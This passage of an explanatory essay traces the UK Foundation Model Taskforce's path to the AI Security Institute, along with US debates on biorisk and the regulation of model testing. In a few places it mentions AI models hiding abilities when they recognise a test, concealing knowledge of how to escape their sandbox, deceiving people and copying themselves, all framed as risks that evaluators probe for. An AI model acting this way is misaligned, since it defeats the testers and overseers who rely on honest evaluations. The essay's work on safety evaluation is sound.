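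The three states have adopted measures similar to some that the witnesses supported in 2023. All three witnesses nodded when Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report failures, and Bengio had asked for audits. However, none of the states licenses developers or has adopted the recalls Russell proposed.

The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in June to suspend such laws for three years, and that one safety group said their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Giving up state laws in exchange for a federal power to block models could improve safety overall, but only if the government were willing to use that power.

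### Was Amodei right about biology?

Amodei told the senators to target 2025 and 2026, and said that without restraints by then "we're going to have a really bad time".

The companies' own reports partly support him. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, found that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 for similar reasons.

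So the alarm came roughly when Amodei expected, but saying "we can't rule it out" is much weaker than saying AI can supply every missing step. The best laboratory evidence is also less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core sequence, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and today's models are far more capable than the ones it tested. No large-scale biological attack using AI is publicly known.

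Most of the restraints that arrived by Amodei's deadline came from the companies. This counts in favour of voluntary action, but voluntary action leaves the public dependent on each developer's judgement about when a model has become dangerous. Hickenlooper was still asking for federal measures on biological risk in November 2026.

Congress first paid attention to a different danger. In their September letter, Hawley and Blumenthal cited swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites, one of the two events that Russell's kill switch was supposed to stop. That makes Mowshowitz's complaint about emphasis look stronger. Blumenthal had raised AI agents at the 2023 hearing, when he asked about AutoGPT, an early attempt to make chatbots take actions on the internet. Amodei replied that such systems were not very effective yet, but "they may be a taste of the future".

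## Whether a team of experts inside government was the best hope

Russell and Bengio wanted an American agency that could license AI developers and punish them. Britain already had a team at work when they testified, but it was small and had no legal powers. Its supporters on LessWrong thought that government most needed technical knowledge in its own ranks, and that more staff and legal powers might follow.

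### The vaccine precedent

The Foundation Model Taskforce took its name from the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers copied its design from the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, a small team led by a venture capitalist. In 2020 that team ordered vaccines from several makers before anyone knew which would work. A LessWrong commenter recalled that it had moved fast on a new problem that regular scientific institutions were handling badly, and had done much better than expected.

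Like the UK's Vaccine Taskforce, the AI taskforce was led by an investor, Ian Hogarth, who had publicly called for the race to "God-like AI" to slow down. The government promised the AI taskforce the same "agility and delegated authority" as the vaccine one, and had Hogarth report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe.

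One weakness of the comparison is that the vaccine team could bargain, because vaccine makers wanted the British government's orders. AI companies were raising billions from investors and did not need Hogarth's £100 million. He needed access to their models, and they had promised only that it would be "early or priority".

### The case for joining

A few weeks after the appointment, Mowshowitz wrote a short post asking LessWrong's readers to help the Taskforce. He believed it was "the highest leverage opportunity currently available", except possibly for founding a large organisation of one's own. He was confident that it had strong backing for the moment and was focused on the risk of extinction. It had money but too few people, and only a few months to establish itself before Britain's AI summit in November.

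Few readers could act on this, because the Taskforce asked on its form for experience in evaluating language models, training them or studying their effects on society. Mowshowitz believed it mostly wanted people who could start at once. When someone asked whether volunteers could help with translation, websites or research, he said he didn't know of any such scheme.

Mowshowitz also thought that if Hogarth's team failed, there would probably be no second attempt. When a reader asked why, he replied that opponents would use the failure against any later proposal, and that the politicians who had used up their influence on the first team would be unable to fight back. Another commenter agreed that a second attempt was unlikely soon, but expected circumstances to change enough for one eventually. The commenter's forecast seems better, because the technology was improving so quickly that a serious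 accident could have revived the idea even if Hogarth's team had failed.

### Doubts in the threads

The Taskforce was at first less obviously concerned with safety. According to *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, it grew out of a government white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The first announcement mentioned making Britain a world leader in foundation models. One commenter on a LessWrong post that welcomed the funding thought Britain was mainly paying to join an arms race, and called the talk of safety "mostly straightforward safety-washing". Another feared that much of the budget would go into building a model.

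The post's author answered that Hogarth had spoken publicly about the danger of human extinction, and that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just said the work would be about safety. The author argued that supporters should quote Sunak in articles to make it harder for the government to change course. The author added that if the Taskforce did speed up AI development, its $125 million would be tiny compared with the $21 billion that investors had put into the leading companies that year.

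The sceptic accepted that the names counted for something, but not much. People worried about extinction had joined or founded projects before, and some of those projects had mainly made AI more powerful. Another commenter pointed out that Sam Altman had also shown awareness of the risks. This was a fair objection to judging a project by its staff, but it applied less well to the Taskforce's later plans, which readers could judge directly.

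A commenter on Mowshowitz's post warned that British voters would almost certainly vote out the Conservative government within about a year. The commenter thought Labour was less open to the kind of arguments made on LessWrong and would probably worry more about chatbots "saying mean things to disadvantaged groups" and about workers losing their jobs.

### Conjecture's case for more power

On 21 July, the day of the White House commitments, Conjecture published its advice to the Taskforce. Its publicity proposals included a website modelled on Britain's Covid dashboard and a voluntary questionnaire asking each company how likely its AI was to cause human extinction. If a company declined to answer, the site would show a blank or the Taskforce's best guess.

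Conjecture's main argument was that evaluations could not certify a model as safe. Testers mostly gave a model many different prompts and watched what it did. This could show that a model was able to help design a weapon, but not that it was unable to, because testers might not have found the right prompt.

A clean test result is still some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If testers think there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and their tests would detect it nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9%. If the tests would detect it only half the time, the chance falls only to about 33%. In 2023 nobody knew the detection rate, and a model that could recognise a test and hide its abilities would lower it. Conjecture was right that a clean result was not enough to certify a model, but this was no reason to stop testing.

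Conjecture wanted the Taskforce to test models at intervals during training and to end the run if a model failed. Forbidding release would be too late, because the company would still have a finished model that staff could use internally, thieves could steal or customers in another country could buy. It also asked for audits, monitoring of large computing clusters, and a legal power to request a halt.

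### How the two thresholds would work

Testing requires a model that is at least partly trained. Conjecture therefore proposed two limits that a government could apply before training began, based on the total number of calculations in a training run. Runs at or above the lower limit, the "Frontier Threshold", would face close monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits. Runs at or above the higher limit, the "Horizon Threshold", would be illegal by default. Anything below the lower limit would stay with other regulators.

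In an invented example, a cluster performs 10¹⁹ calculations a second, the lower threshold is 10²⁵, and the higher is 10²⁶.

| Length of run | Total calculations | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²³ | Outside the Taskforce's remit |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | Monitoring, reporting and audits |
| 120 days | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Banned by default |

The company would know which row it was in before it started a run, and would have to register large runs in advance. It would not need to agree with the government about how dangerous the model might be.

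But the number of calculations is only a rough guide to danger. If researchers found a method twice as efficient, the company could train an equally capable model in 60 days, using 5.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and escape the ban. To allow for this, Conjecture's proposal let the government lower both thresholds. The government could also relax the ban if someone produced a credible plan for predicting and controlling such systems. A commenter on one of Mowshowitz's June digests doubted that any such scheme could keep up. The commenter thought limits on computing power might help for a while and then fail suddenly when somebody discovered a much more efficient algorithm.

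Another problem was that most of the leading developers trained their models in America, where Britain could not stop a training run. Conjecture wanted the registration rule to apply to any company that wished to operate in Britain, but this would have worked only if the companies valued British customers more than their freedom to train models.

At least one reader seems to have mistaken all this for official policy. The commenter called it much more impressive than most government output and suggested a title saying, incorrectly, that the UK was "taking a hard line on foundation model training".

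### Clark's case for measurement first

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* that summer, and stressed that his advice might not match the company's views. He wanted evaluation to be the core of the Taskforce's work, and thought it first had to be able to put any prompt to any frontier model. He expected ordinary API access to be enough for about 90% of the work, with the weights needed mainly for models that had leaked.

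To test for misalignment, Clark tentatively suggested asking a model how to break out of the restricted computer environment it was running in, and checking whether it concealed what it knew. For misuse, he wanted the government to focus on areas where it had an advantage over companies, such as checking a model's answers against classified information.

Clark thought testing was hard, and compared it to a scene in *The Simpsons* in which a character keeps stepping on rakes. In hundreds of conversations, he had found that policymakers assumed good tests already existed. He thought the Taskforce would help them just by trying hard and showing how difficult testing was.

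Clark and Conjecture agreed that the tests of 2023 were poor, but disagreed about what to do until better ones existed. Clark gave regulatory ideas lower priority because he thought a team that could measure a danger would write better rules about it, and that proposing rules makes enemies inside government. Conjecture thought rules were needed before the measurements were ready.

Clark had an obvious conflict of interest, since the Taskforce would be testing his company's models and his plan gave it no power to stop them. He nonetheless expected companies to capture their regulators by default, and thought officials without technical staff would end up "brainwashed" by industry. He estimated that the team would need 15 to 20 people. But in one of his examples, ministers would allow a release "only if our own experts can evaluate the model", which would have required the same sort of authority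 Conjecture was asking for.

### The first eleven weeks

The Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report, which a user copied to LessWrong in September, was much closer to Clark's plan. The taskforce said its job was to evaluate risk at the frontier, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience and had hired from DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

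Total years of experience is an odd measure of a team, since ten people with five years each would match two with 25. The hiring was fast, though, and the names would have impressed LessWrong's readers. Bengio, who had testified in Washington in July, joined Christiano on the advisory board. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research. ARC Evals, which had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves, agreed to work on risks just beyond the frontier. The security firm Trail of Bits took on the risk of hacking.

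The LessWrong copy still shows the start-up style. Its biography of Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, ends with "IYKYK", internet shorthand for "if you know, you know". The official page now mentions his 18 years in the civil service instead.

The report said that the leading companies had committed to "deep model access". It did not explain how deep this access would be, or what would happen if a company withdrew its commitment.

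### From Taskforce to Institute

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. Sunak made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The following February, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported that the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release. The institute examined models' chemical, biological and hacking abilities, their effects on society, how well their safeguards held up, and whether they could replicate themselves, deceive people or build more powerful AI.

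The sceptics who expected the money to go into building a British model were therefore wrong about the Taskforce, though their suspicion fits the government's wider spending better. In June 2025 ministers set aside £2 billion for a plan to expand AI in Britain, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put the Institute's share at £240 million, or 12%. A new unit to support British AI companies could receive up to £500 million.

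Labour won the election in July 2024, as the commenter had predicted, but kept the Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, almost the opposite of what the commenter had feared. Loss of control remained part of its work. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes work with the Institute on how to respond to serious incidents caused by AI agents.

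Labour has funded the AI Security Institute steadily. The science department, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025/26, and DSIT's later plans allowed £60 million a year until 2029/30, a small cut even before inflation. In October 2026 the Treasury announced an AI package that included £120 million for the Institute (Ingham, 2026, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*). The Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, several times the size of the team Clark had sketched.

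*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the team "highly effective". It credits the team with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and reports that evaluators in several countries use Inspect, the team's free testing software. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Finding dozens of flaws shows that the testing was worth doing, but not how many flaws the testers missed, which was Conjecture's point, or how often a company delayed a model because of what they found.

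### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute lost access to some of the models it was set up to test. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American officials had examined them. An official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

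The White House backed down after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on 12 October. The same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the Institute was testing the latest models. He also asked developers who could not control the risks to "not release the system", but he had no power to stop them.

The interruption was short, but it showed the weakness in the promise of June 2023. Labour was still interested, and the Institute had the expertise Hogarth set out to recruit, but it could do little while a foreign government was telling the companies to wait.

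### The missing legal powers

Three years after Conjecture's proposals, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached some similar conclusions in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee called the Institute's work "invaluable" but pointed out that the Institute was not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee it would see a model before release or that a company would act when the two disagreed about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal right to obtain models or power to halt their deployment, and weak controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased systems. This last gap was why Conjecture had wanted to intervene before a model was finished.

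The government has started to seek some powers. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Consultation and further regulations would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse, provided an essential service such as an energy company relies on the model.

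Smith objects that Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer and depends on American and Chinese models, so a strict law might just delay those models' arrival. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. These figures don't measure how much delay an inspection power would add, but they suggest that companies are sometimes willing to make British customers wait, which would weaken any threat to exclude a model from the market. A legal right to test would not have fully solved September's problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between a British law and a request from the White House.
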